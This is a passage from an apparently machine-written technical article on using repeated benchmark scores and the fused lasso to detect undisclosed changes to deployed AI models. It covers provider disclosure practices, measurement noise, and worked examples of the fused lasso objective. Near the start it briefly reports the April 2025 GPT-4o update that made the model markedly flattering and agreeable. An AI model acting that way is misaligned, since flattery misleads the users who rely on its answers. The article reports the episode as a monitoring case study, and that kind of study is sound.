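# Detecting Silent AI Model Updates from Repeated Evaluation Scores with the Fused Lasso

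## Silent model updates and what an outside monitor can see

A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Most people and companies that use large language models do not have their own copy. They send requests over the internet to an endpoint, meaning an address and a model name, and the provider's computers send back answers. The provider can change the system behind the endpoint at any time. The user's software keeps working without errors, but the answers may be better, worse or just different.

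An outside monitor can look for silent updates by giving the system the same test repeatedly and watching for a lasting shift in the scores. Scores vary from day to day even when the provider has changed nothing, so the monitor needs a rule for telling a shift from ordinary variation. The fused lasso, a statistical method, is one candidate. It fits a series of flat levels to the scores and penalizes every jump between levels, so it keeps a jump only where the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. How well this can work depends first on what providers change and how much of it an outsider can see.

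### What can change behind an endpoint

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by where in the deployed system they happen. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, through processes such as further training or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. The system layer is what surrounds the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), the classifiers that block unsafe requests, the tools and documents the model can use, the routing rules that determine which model handles a request, and the amount of computation allowed per answer. At the surface layer, the chatbot and the programming interface (API) may behave differently under the same name, or a chatbot may switch models during a session.

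Under this scheme, an undisclosed change to a safety classifier is a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. This suits anyone who monitors by testing, because a test score depends on the whole system and can shift when any layer changes. However, the score alone does not show which layer changed.

Disclosure can also be partial. Abraham and Bucknall's working definition treats a change as silent unless the provider ties it to a named version and an effective date, so a change disclosed only in a vague release note still counts as silent. The best-known borderline case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, which made the model markedly more flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle,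 and that its release notes contained too little information. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier model that took about a day.

Within a week, the model changed, then the prompt, then the model again. A daily test would have collected two or three scores from the update at full strength, and a test run against the API would have measured a different deployment. The choice of questions would have mattered more than the test's frequency or where it was run. OpenAI's own pre-release evaluations generally looked good because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. An outsider running a daily mathematics test might well have seen no change.

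### Aliases and snapshots

Using the same model name for every test does not ensure that the model stays the same. Some names denote a single frozen version, called a snapshot, but others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced on 13 June 2023 that requests to the name gpt-4 would go to a new snapshot, gpt-4-0613, from 27 June. Developers who wanted the old behaviour could request gpt-4-0314 by name. Somebody testing gpt-4 every day across 27 June would have tested two different models under the same name.

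Providers often change the model behind an alias. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company switched chat-latest, which follows the model used in ChatGPT, to a new model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Google Cloud says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model.

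A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic's model names have no dates, but each refers to a fixed snapshot. At Google, even a name with a version number can be redirected to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it on 8 October and began automatically routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash.

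Even a true snapshot name does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for the life of a name, but warns that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. If a user notices something odd under a previously stable name, the company considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

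OpenAI has made such changes without renaming the models. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had impaired both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. According to an earlier entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, it made a smaller fix of the same kind to GPT-5.4 in March and told customers they did not need to do anything. In February, it made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster by reworking the software that serves it, and said the weights had not changed.

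All of these changes were public, so none was a silent update. But each happened under the same name, and some could change a test score. Anyone who finds a shift in scores therefore has to read the provider's changelog before attributing it to a silent update.

### How much providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much the public record would help an outside monitor. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies, the traceability of safety evaluations and similar topics. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, and used four further questions for seven hosts that serve other companies' models. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

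All nine providers expose some kind of versioned model name. Five document a name that users can pin to one snapshot, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven publish quantitative safety results. But none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the published evaluation, and the model name returned with an answer is only the provider's own claim.

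OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers call dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The document does not match the two sets of names, so customers cannot tell from it which results apply to the model they call. Anthropic came closest to providing this link by naming a pinned snapshot in its evaluation, but an outsider still cannot check that the company serves that snapshot.

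The obstacle does not seem to be technical. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its files, so a tester who records the hash can later check that the deployment is bit-for-bit identical.

A single rater assigned the scorecard's scores. A co-author then audited the evidence, but nobody independently scored the providers a second time. The scorecard also measures what companies disclose, not what they do, so a provider with a low score may never have made a silent update. Still, the zero means that an outsider who wants to know whether a model has changed will have to test it.

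Such a tester has quite limited access to the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary user who can choose a prompt and a temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), collect the answers, and then decide whether the model's parameters have changed. Even this access is shrinking. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, which show how likely each word was under the model. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. Several of the more sensitive detection methods need temperature control or log probabilities, while scoring answers to a fixed set of questions needs only the answers.

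Outside monitors also face contractual limits. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either outright, as Cohere does, or through broader clauses against building competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

### A large change in a test score: GPT-4 in 2023

The most-cited measurement of a model changing over time is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same 1,000 questions, each asking whether a number was prime. Half of the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months.

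Much of GPT-4's fall came from a change in how it answered. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version mostly gave only a verdict, about four characters long, and called almost every number composite. When Chen and colleagues left out the request to reason, the gap shrank, with the March version scoring 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

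This study is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change a great deal between versions. It does not show that OpenAI secretly changed GPT-4, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Both versions had dates in their names and were available side by side, and OpenAI had announced the move from one to the other.

Researchers also dispute whether GPT-4 got *worse*. The first version of the study by Chen and colleagues tested only primes. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" while the June model nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that the behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a lost capability. Chen and colleagues then added composites and still found a steep fall in accuracy. The choice of composites probably explains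 much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in five, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30.

A monitor that tracks only a model's score can miss a change in its answers. On a test that is half primes and half hard composites, a model that always answers "prime" scores 50%, as does one that always answers "composite". A provider could swap one for the other, reversing every answer, without changing the score.

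Real benchmarks show a milder form of the same cancellation. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of two model families on each evaluation item (a single question or task). It found no reliable change on 78.7% of items between Llama 3 and 3.1, and on 72.0% between Qwen 2.5 and 3. Many of these were items that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Among the rest, large gains and large losses largely offset each other, leaving a small improvement in the average. On a typical item that did change, the success rate rose or fell by 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

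A monitor that keeps only the average score will therefore miss updates that leave the average unchanged, and no statistical method can detect them from the average alone. The remaining problem is detecting, in noisy data, the updates that do change the average.

### The statistical problem

Write *y*_*t* for the score on day *t*. Write μ_*t* for the true level that day, the average one would get by running the same test over and over without end. Then

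*y*_*t* = μ_*t* + ε_*t*,

where ε_*t* is noise that averages out to zero. Its standard deviation, σ, is the noise level. The basic model assumes that the true level stays constant from one day to the next except at a few dates, the change points, where it moves to a new value and stays there. The monitor sees only the scores *y*_1 to *y*_*n*, called the score series, and has to infer from them whether the level ever moved and when.

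The flat-level model fits a provider that replaces one snapshot with another overnight. It fits a gradual rollout less well, because the level changes over several days as more traffic reaches the new version. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that a deployed system may not settle after a change and that successive observations may depend on one another. The flat-level model is therefore a simplification, but it is a reasonable starting point for a fixed test sent to the same endpoint every day.

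The running example is a test of 50 items, each worth two points, run once a day for 60 days on a system with a true pass rate of 58%. If the answers are independent and each has a 58% chance of being correct, the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of the daily score, is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points. Even if the system never changes, the score will land between 51% and 65% on about two days in three, and outside the range from 44% to 72% on roughly three of the 60 days.

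Now suppose the provider swaps in a weaker model and the true level drops ten points, to 48%. The difference between two consecutive daily scores has a standard deviation of 7 × √2, or 9.9 points, so even with no update, a drop of ten points or more happens about one time in six. That would give about ten false alarms in 60 days. Averages over longer stretches are steadier, and the mean of ten days' scores has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points if the noise on different days is independent. The evidence for an update is that the lower scores persist, so a method that looks for flat levels is a natural one to try.

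Looking back over a finished record is very different from raising an alarm as the data arrive. With a finished record, the analyst has all 60 scores and can use the days before and after a change to work out when it happened. The basic fused lasso does this by fitting all the levels to the whole series at once.

Raising an alarm is harder, because on the morning after an update there is just one new score to go on. Xie sets the task out in its usual form. Each day the monitor computes a detection statistic *W*_*t* from the scores so far, and it raises an alarm on the first day that the statistic exceeds a threshold *b*:

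τ = inf{ *t* ≥ 1 : *W*_*t* > *b* }.

Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the detection delay, the time from a change to the first alarm about it, but causes more false alarms. Refitting the fused lasso every morning turns it into an alarm, but each refit is another chance for a false alarm. An error rate calculated for a single fit to a complete 60-day record therefore does not apply to 60 daily fits to a growing record.

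### The missing study

Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found monitors for deployed models and work on detecting change points with the fused lasso, but no published study that combines the two.

*On change point detection using the fused lasso method* (2014) derives probability bounds for the method. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) tests it on a simulated series of 1,000 points with flat levels and jumps. The method found the true change points and some spurious ones. Neither paper examines scores from a deployed AI model.

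The monitors use other techniques. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some providers return with each word, and reports changes between June and December 2025 on endpoints at seven providers, including xAI and Azure. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes comparing one host's answers each day with those of all the other hosts serving the same model. Xie's paper, the closest in theory, treats monitoring language models as a change-point problem but does not mention the fused lasso.

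The closest example in practice is *GardenBench*, a set of about a hundred everyday tasks that Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) run once a day on models from seven companies, for less than $50 per run. This produces the kind of score series that the fused lasso takes as input. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, they saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests a connection, but nine daily scores are a short record, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues say only that performance "may have worsened". In their main run, in the second half of August, scores varied enough from day to day that the order of the top three models kept changing.

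Nobody seems to have run the fused lasso on such a record and checked its jumps against known updates. Until someone does, judgments of the method for this purpose have to rely on theory, calculation, and results from related monitors.

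## Collecting the scores and measuring their noise

To run the fused lasso on a deployed model, an analyst needs a series of scores and a good estimate of their noise level σ. The way the analyst collects the scores limits what any method can find in them, and σ determines how large a jump must be to count as evidence of a change.

### What to score

The usual score to track is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, but the same answers can provide other series with almost no extra work. A monitor can count refusals and format errors (answers that the grading program cannot read) and record the length of each answer. In 2023, GPT-4 mostly stopped showing its reasoning on the prime-number questions, and a chart of answer length would have revealed this change regardless of accuracy.

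A monitor needs a rule for scoring refusals. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and chat interfaces, and left refusals and unreadable answers out of the scores. This made little difference to their results because they could score 99.9% of the answers, but it could mislead in a monitor. Suppose a model gets 29 of 50 items right, and after an update it refuses five of the items it used to get wrong. If the monitor drops the refusals, accuracy rises from 58% to 29/45, or 64%, although the model answers no additional item correctly. It is safer to divide by 50 every day and record refusals and format errors as separate series.

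A request that fails because of a usage limit or a server fault gives no information about the model's answers. The public tracker *Did They Nerf Claude?* asks Claude models 50 expert-level science questions twice a day through an ordinary subscription. Its operators removed 21 runs affected by weekly usage caps or partial backend failures, and six early runs that had used 200 questions instead of 50. These deletions are reasonable, but it is better to set the rule for them before seeing the scores. For example, the rule could be to rerun an incomplete test within the hour or, failing that, to record the day as missing.

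Each extra series also adds a chance of a false alarm. With four independent series, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. A monitor can limit this by naming one main series in advance and using the others to interpret changes in it.

The scores also have to be collected through the same interface throughout. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface. Switching from one to the other halfway through the record could create a shift of that size even if the model hadn't changed.

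### Which items to use

Items that a model always gets right or always gets wrong add no noise to the score, but they also respond little to small changes in the model. To see the trade-off, assume that an update shifts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same small amount δ on every item. An item with pass rate *p* then moves by about δ*p*(1 − *p*), while the standard deviation of a single answer is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The ratio of signal to noise is

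δ√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

which is highest at a pass rate of 50%. On this measure it takes about five items with a pass rate of 95% to match one item at 50%.

Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes an extreme version of this idea. The method tests thousands of very short inputs and keeps those that do not always produce the same first token (a word or part of a word). For these inputs, the model is on the border between two outputs, so almost any change to it is likely to alter how often each output appears.

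Easy items can also be useful. Wang and colleagues included six older benchmarks on which leading models score close to the maximum, because a drop from there is easy to see. This works for detecting large losses, but the scores have little room to rise if a model improves.

Items that always give the same result under one model version can also change under the next. In *Beyond the Mean*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive model versions, ten times each. Llama 3 got 906 of them wrong every time and 524 right every time. Based on the paper's counts, at least 382 of these 1,430 items gave a different result under Llama 3.1, although some may have differed by only one answer in ten, which could be chance. A sensible test therefore consists mostly of items of medium difficulty, with some that the model has always passed.

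Finding those items takes a pilot run, whose scores should stay out of the series. Items chosen for doing badly in a few trial runs will tend to do better afterwards, even if the model stays the same, because some of the failures were bad luck. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, among the items that the older version passed at most 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none deteriorated. Among those it passed at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because an item with a pass rate near zero has little room to fall. A monitor that joined pilot scores to later scores could find a convincing but false shift on the day the pilot ended.

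### Repeats, schedule and cost

An evaluation that collects 200 answers a day can ask 200 items once each or 50 items four times each. The daily average is equally noisy in both cases if the items stay the same from day to day and the two sets have the same mix of difficulty. Using more items covers more kinds of behaviour, but repeating them shows how much the answers to each item vary. A practical compromise is to ask each item once on ordinary days and several times on a few calibration days.

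The monitor must also choose between frequent small tests and occasional large ones. If each daily test has a noise level of 7 points, the average of seven tests has a noise level of 7/√7, or about 2.6 points. One weekly test with seven times as many items would have the same noise level if the noise comes only from the answers and the choice of items. With daily tests, the monitor can date a change more precisely and react sooner.

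Public trackers use different schedules. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes coding tests every four hours, reasoning and tool-use tests every day, and a small hourly probe. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes six runs a day, each compared only with the run before it. Because this comparison ignores most of the record, after a lasting drop the tracker would compare the second low score with the first and report the model as stable, even though it has become worse.

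Cost can end a monitoring project early. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that Jacob Phillips's DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day on a version of the general benchmark HELM Lite, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is about 25 cents per run and $200 in total, for up to 160 scores per model. Five dollars a day is a small expense for a company or a regulator, but an individual would have to pay it for as long as the monitoring lasted.

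The price depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. The same paper puts the cost of asking GPT-4.1 a hundred algebra questions every hour, with answers of at most five tokens, at $332 a year. Running the test once a day would cost about $14 a year. GardenBench costs up to $50 per run, so 60 daily runs could cost $3,000. On a small budget, a long series of short questions is therefore much easier to afford than a long series of realistic tasks.

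### The noise of a pass rate

Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model passes an item with probability *p*, the mean of its score is *p* and the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent answers add up, and dividing their total by *N* to get an average divides the variance by *N*². For a fixed set of *N* items with pass rates *p*_1 to *p*_*N*, the noise of the daily score is therefore

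σ² = (1/*N*²) Σ *p*_*i*(1 − *p*_*i*).

If all 50 items have a pass rate of 58%, this gives the 7.0 points of the running example. Items are rarely that uniform. Suppose instead that the model always passes 20 of them, always fails 10, and passes each of the other 20 with probability 45%. The average is still (20 + 9)/50 = 58%, but only 20 items vary, so the noise level is √(20 × 0.45 × 0.55)/50, or 4.4 points.

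This smaller figure applies only if the monitor reuses the same 50 items every day. If it draws 50 new items each day from a large pool with the same mix, some days will have more easy items than others. The pass rates in this pool have a variance of 0.145, which adds √(0.145/50), or 5.4 points, of noise. The squares of independent noise sources add, so the total is √(4.4² + 5.4²), or 7.0 points, the same as the earlier noise level.

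Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Averaging over repeats reduces only the prediction noise, so repeats do much less for a test with new items every day:

| Daily test, with the same mix of difficulty | Noise with the same items every day | Noise with new items every day |
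|---|---|---|
| 50 items, one answer each | 4.4 points | 7.0 points |
| 50 items, four answers each | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 200 items, one answer each | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |

With new items every day, the monitor would need about 123 of them to match the precision of 50 fixed ones.

Wang warns against reporting prediction noise alone in most evaluations, because people usually want to know about an ability that extends beyond the particular questions. Change detection is an exception because it tests whether one endpoint still answers the same items in the same way, so the fixed-item formula is the right one. A claim that the model has become worse at science in general would also have to account for the choice of items. Another risk of using fixed items is that a provider could eventually train on them.

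Temperature also affects the noise. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and found that most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature should therefore make scores on a fixed set of items steadier, if the provider still lets users set it.

The running example keeps σ at 7 points. This is a cautious value for a fixed test with items of mixed difficulty, and it allows for day-to-day variation that the fixed-item formula does not include.

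### Estimating the noise from the data

The formulas require pass rates that nobody knows in advance, and they assume that answers are independent. A monitor should therefore also measure σ.

One way is to run the whole test several times in a day. Taking the standard deviation of the resulting totals seems natural, but with five totals the estimate is typically wrong by about a third. The answers to individual items contain much more information. If the model passes item *i* in a share *q*_*i* of *K* runs, then

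estimated σ² = (1/*N*²) Σ *q*_*i*(1 − *q*_*i*) × *K*/(*K* − 1).

In a simulation by Wang with 100 items, each run five times, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate. For the mixed 50-item test above, five runs are enough to estimate σ with a typical error of about 4%.

Runs on the same day miss anything that varies between days, such as the hardware that serves the requests. Differences between successive days include it. If the true level is constant and the noise is independent, *y*_*t* − *y*_(*t*−1) has variance 2σ², which suggests the estimate

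estimated σ² = Σ(*y*_*t* − *y*_(*t*−1))² / (2(*n* − 1)).

The advantage of this estimate over the ordinary standard deviation of the series is that a lasting shift affects only one of the differences. For 60 days of scores with a noise level of 7 points and a 10-point drop halfway through, the ordinary standard deviation is about 8.6 points because it includes the drop as noise, while the estimate from differences is about 7.1. A monitor that used the higher figure would be less likely to detect the drop. When nothing has changed, the estimate from differences is slightly less precise, with a typical error of 11% over 60 days compared with 9% for the ordinary standard deviation.

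The monitor needs a more robust estimate of σ when a record has several shifts or a few days with very low scores. Dividing the median of the absolute differences by 0.954 gives σ if the noise follows a normal distribution. This estimate is crude on a 50-item test because scores move in steps of two points. A median difference of 6 points would imply a σ of 6.3, and a median of 8 would imply 8.4.

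The same-day and day-to-day noise estimates are both worth making and comparing. If repeats on one day imply noise of 4.4 points and differences between days imply 7, some other source is adding about 5.4 points of variation from day to day, which asking each item more often in a single session will not remove.

### When noise carries over from day to day

Scores on neighbouring days may resemble each other even if nobody has updated the model. A provider might, for example, be short of computing capacity for a week and serve some requests differently until the shortage ends. Statisticians call this serial dependence. A simple model of it is

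ε_*t* = ρε_(*t*−1) + *new noise*,

where ρ is the correlation between one day's noise and the next day's.

Serial dependence produces runs of good or bad days that look like new levels. With independent noise of 7 points, the averages of two consecutive ten-day periods differ by six points or more about one time in 18. If ρ is 0.5, this happens more than one time in five. The fused lasso could fit flat stretches to such runs as readily as to an update.

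Estimating the noise from successive differences adds to the problem. Neighbouring scores that resemble each other have small differences, so the estimate equals the true variance multiplied by 1 − ρ. When ρ is 0.5, a true noise level of 7 points is estimated as 4.9. The monitor would therefore underestimate the noise under the same conditions that produce false shifts.

ρ is hard to measure because a shift in the level of the scores can look like correlated noise. A ten-point drop in the middle of a series whose independent noise has a standard deviation of 7 points creates a correlation of about 0.34 between successive scores. The monitor should therefore compute the correlation within stretches that seem to have a constant level, after subtracting the average of each stretch. Even with 60 undisturbed days, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true ρ of 0.2 could easily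 go unnoticed.

Averaging the scores by week gives some protection against correlated noise, because noise that fades within two or three days adds little correlation between one week's average and the next. However, the monitor then has to wait longer to confirm a change.

### Daily and weekly cycles

A more regular kind of dependence would arise if a model performed better at some hours or on some days of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for such cycles in a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. They sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. The question listed four statements about batteries and light bulbs, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each one it classified correctly.

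The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632, with no significant trend over time. Tschisgale and Wulff broke the series down into waves of different lengths. Six passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance, and their sum had a range of 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. There was no peak at 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

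These figures probably overstate the cycles considerably. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so around four should have passed by chance. Sampling noise can also account for nearly all the variance in the study's averages. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The power of the six peaks adds up to 0.0014, and if that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is 0.0069. The difference would correspond to real movements with a standard deviation of about one point, compared with the 3.7 points that the 20.3% implies.

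Other evidence also points to small effects. Wang and colleagues checked 50,173 answers from seven systems and found that the hour of day explained at most 0.11% of the variation in correctness on a given question, and the day of the week at most 0.04%. Tschisgale and Wulff analysed averages of ten answers, but even when converted to single answers, their cycles would explain about 2%, many times more than Wang and colleagues found. However, most of Wang and colleagues' tests lasted only a few days per model, so they were poorly suited to finding a weekly rhythm. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, but its average results were fairly stable.

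*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured traffic to hosted open-weight models and found the fewest requests at around 6 to 8 in the morning and the most at around 3 to 4 in the afternoon. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers under heavy load may send requests to cheaper, compressed versions of a model, which would lower answer quality. They did not test this explanation, and their results come from one question and one model.

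Precautions are easy enough to take anyway. If the monitor runs its test at the same hour every day, a 24-hour cycle adds the same amount to every score and cannot create a shift. A 21-hour cycle repeats eight times in seven days, so it would look like a weekly cycle in daily scores, and averaging over whole weeks cancels it out. Tschisgale and Wulff likewise advise researchers to collect data for one or more full weeks, at evenly spaced times and at least once a day.

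Changing the schedule partway through is the greater danger. Moving the test from early morning to mid-afternoon would turn any daily cycle into a lasting step in the scores, which is what the fused lasso is designed to detect. Scheduling in Coordinated Universal Time avoids a smaller version of this problem when the clocks change. A monitor could also spread its items over the day, sending about six every three hours, as long as each item keeps its time slot.

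### What an average can hide

Even a precise average cannot reveal an update whose gains and losses cancel out, and Cacioli's study shows that real updates can come close to this. It used 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question, divided equally between physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (from 37.0% to 38.6%) and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 (from 44.9% to 47.7%). In the Llama update, 11.0% of items improved reliably and 10.3% deteriorated. In the Qwen update, 15.3% improved and 12.7% deteriorated.

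On a 50-item test with the same proportions, the Llama update would have changed the results on about ten or eleven items but raised the expected score by less than one item. A monitor with a noise level of 7 points, or even 4.4, would be very unlikely to detect that increase in the average score within 60 days.

The paper's exact counts are somewhat doubtful. For Llama, it reports 426 reliable changes among all 2,000 items but 591 within a subset of 952, and the two counts cannot both be right under one cutoff. The stated cutoff is also lenient for items of medium difficulty. An unchanged item with a 50% pass rate would cross it about half the time by chance, since two sets of ten answers often differ by two or more. Still, about 300 Llama items changed by at least 40 points, and sampling noise could explain at most about 110 changes of that size in the subset.

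For Qwen, the number of losses was within the range produced by a permutation test, which recounts the changes after shuffling the version labels. This is weaker evidence against the losses than it seems, because the shuffling appears to swap gains and losses, which tests whether one outnumbers the other and not whether the changes are real. Half of Qwen's reliable changes were 90 points or more, so noise is not a plausible explanation for most of them. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and their versions were openly released, so silent updates to larger systems may produce a different balance of gains and losses.

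Splitting the score by subject can reveal some of this movement. Llama 3.1's score fell in physics but rose in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3's fell in law. But splitting a 50-item test into four equal subjects would double the noise level of each score, from about 7 points to about 14. A monitor also can't easily predict which items will change. Among items that Cacioli could analyse in both model families, the correlation between the two families' changes was only 0.11.

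Keeping the results for each item is more useful if there are enough answers per item. Cacioli also compared the two Llama versions using a single answer per item at temperature zero. That comparison missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the items it flagged had not reliably changed. Three answers per item were enough for a reliability of 0.90, where reliability measures how consistently repeated runs rank the items. A daily test with fixed items collects 30 answers per item in 30 days. If the monitor stores every answer with its date and settings, it can later test each item for changes that don't show in the average.

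## How the fused lasso finds a shift

The fused lasso fits a level to each day of the score series, and each date when the level jumps is a possible update date. For a short record, an analyst can do the calculation by hand.

### The objective

The fitted levels μ_1 to μ_*n* are the ones that minimise

½ Σ (*y*_*t* − μ_*t*)² + λ Σ |μ_*t* − μ_(*t*−1)|.

The first sum covers all *n* days and measures the misfit, the squared distance between each score and its level. The second adds up the sizes of the jumps, up or down, between the *n* − 1 pairs of neighbouring days. The penalty λ is the amount added to the total for each point of jump. If λ is zero, the best fit is the scores themselves. If λ is very large, any jump adds more to the total than it removes from the misfit, so the best fit is a flat line at the overall average.

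Take six daily scores: 60, 58, 62, 50, 52 and 48. They look like three days at about 60 followed by three at about 50. With λ set to 6, four possible fits compare as follows:

| Fit | Half the squared misfit | Total size of jumps | Objective at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores themselves | 0 | 24 | 144 |
| Flat at 55 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| 60 for three days, then 50 | 8 | 10 | 68 |
| 58 for three days, then 52 | 20 | 6 | 56 |

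No other fit does better than the last one. It puts the change in the right place but shows a drop of 6 points, while the averages before and after differ by 10. Its misfit term is 12 higher than that of the 60-and-50 fit, but its penalty is 24 lower.

The right value of λ depends on how the objective is written, which varies between papers. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms with Application to Copy Number Variation* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the ½, so this fit would need a λ of 12. *Multiple Change-Point Estimation With a Total Variation Penalty* (Harchaoui and Lévy-Leduc, 2010) leaves out the ½ and also divides the misfit by the number of days, so λ would be 2. With the objective used here but scores recorded as fractions (0.60 instead of 60), λ would be 0.06. Anyone who copies a value of λ from a paper or program therefore has to check which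 objective it belongs to.

### Why most jumps are exactly zero

The simplest case has two days whose scores differ by *D* points. The best fit moves the two levels towards each other by equal amounts until they differ by some smaller amount *d*, and the objective becomes

¼(*D* − *d*)² + λ*d*.

Its slope in *d* is λ − ½(*D* − *d*). If *D* is greater than 2λ, the minimum is at *d* = *D* − 2λ, where the slope is zero. If *D* is 2λ or less, the slope is positive for every *d* above zero, so the minimum is at exactly zero. For two scores that are eight points apart, the jump is two points at λ = 3 and zero at λ = 4.

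If the penalty were λ*d*² instead of λ*d*, the minimum would be at *D*/(1 + 4λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. At λ = 4 the two levels would still differ by about half a point, and at λ = 100 by 0.02 points. The squared penalty on a very small jump is almost zero, so keeping one always improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The absolute-value penalty adds the same amount for every hundredth of a point, including the last, so the jump disappears once the gain in fit is smaller than that amount.

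A squared penalty also turns a sudden drop into a gradual one. Applied to the six scores with λ = 1, it gives levels of 58.5, 57.8, 57.0, 53.7, 52.2 and 50.8. Every day has a different level, and the largest step is only 3.3 points. This happens because the penalty for one ten-point step is 10²λ = 100λ, while the total for five two-point steps is only 5 × 2²λ = 20λ. The absolute-value penalty is 10λ in both cases, so the scores determine whether the drop is sudden.

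Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016), in *Attributing Hacks*, chose the absolute-value penalty for this reason. They wanted to estimate when attackers began to exploit particular weaknesses in websites, and they expected attack rates to change abruptly, for example when somebody publishes a new exploit. They note as a drawback that the penalty depends on the total size of the jumps, not their number. A drop of ten points therefore adds the same penalty whether it happens in one step or in several steps in the same direction. This is one reason the fused lasso can report spurious extra jumps near a real one.

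### From images to score series

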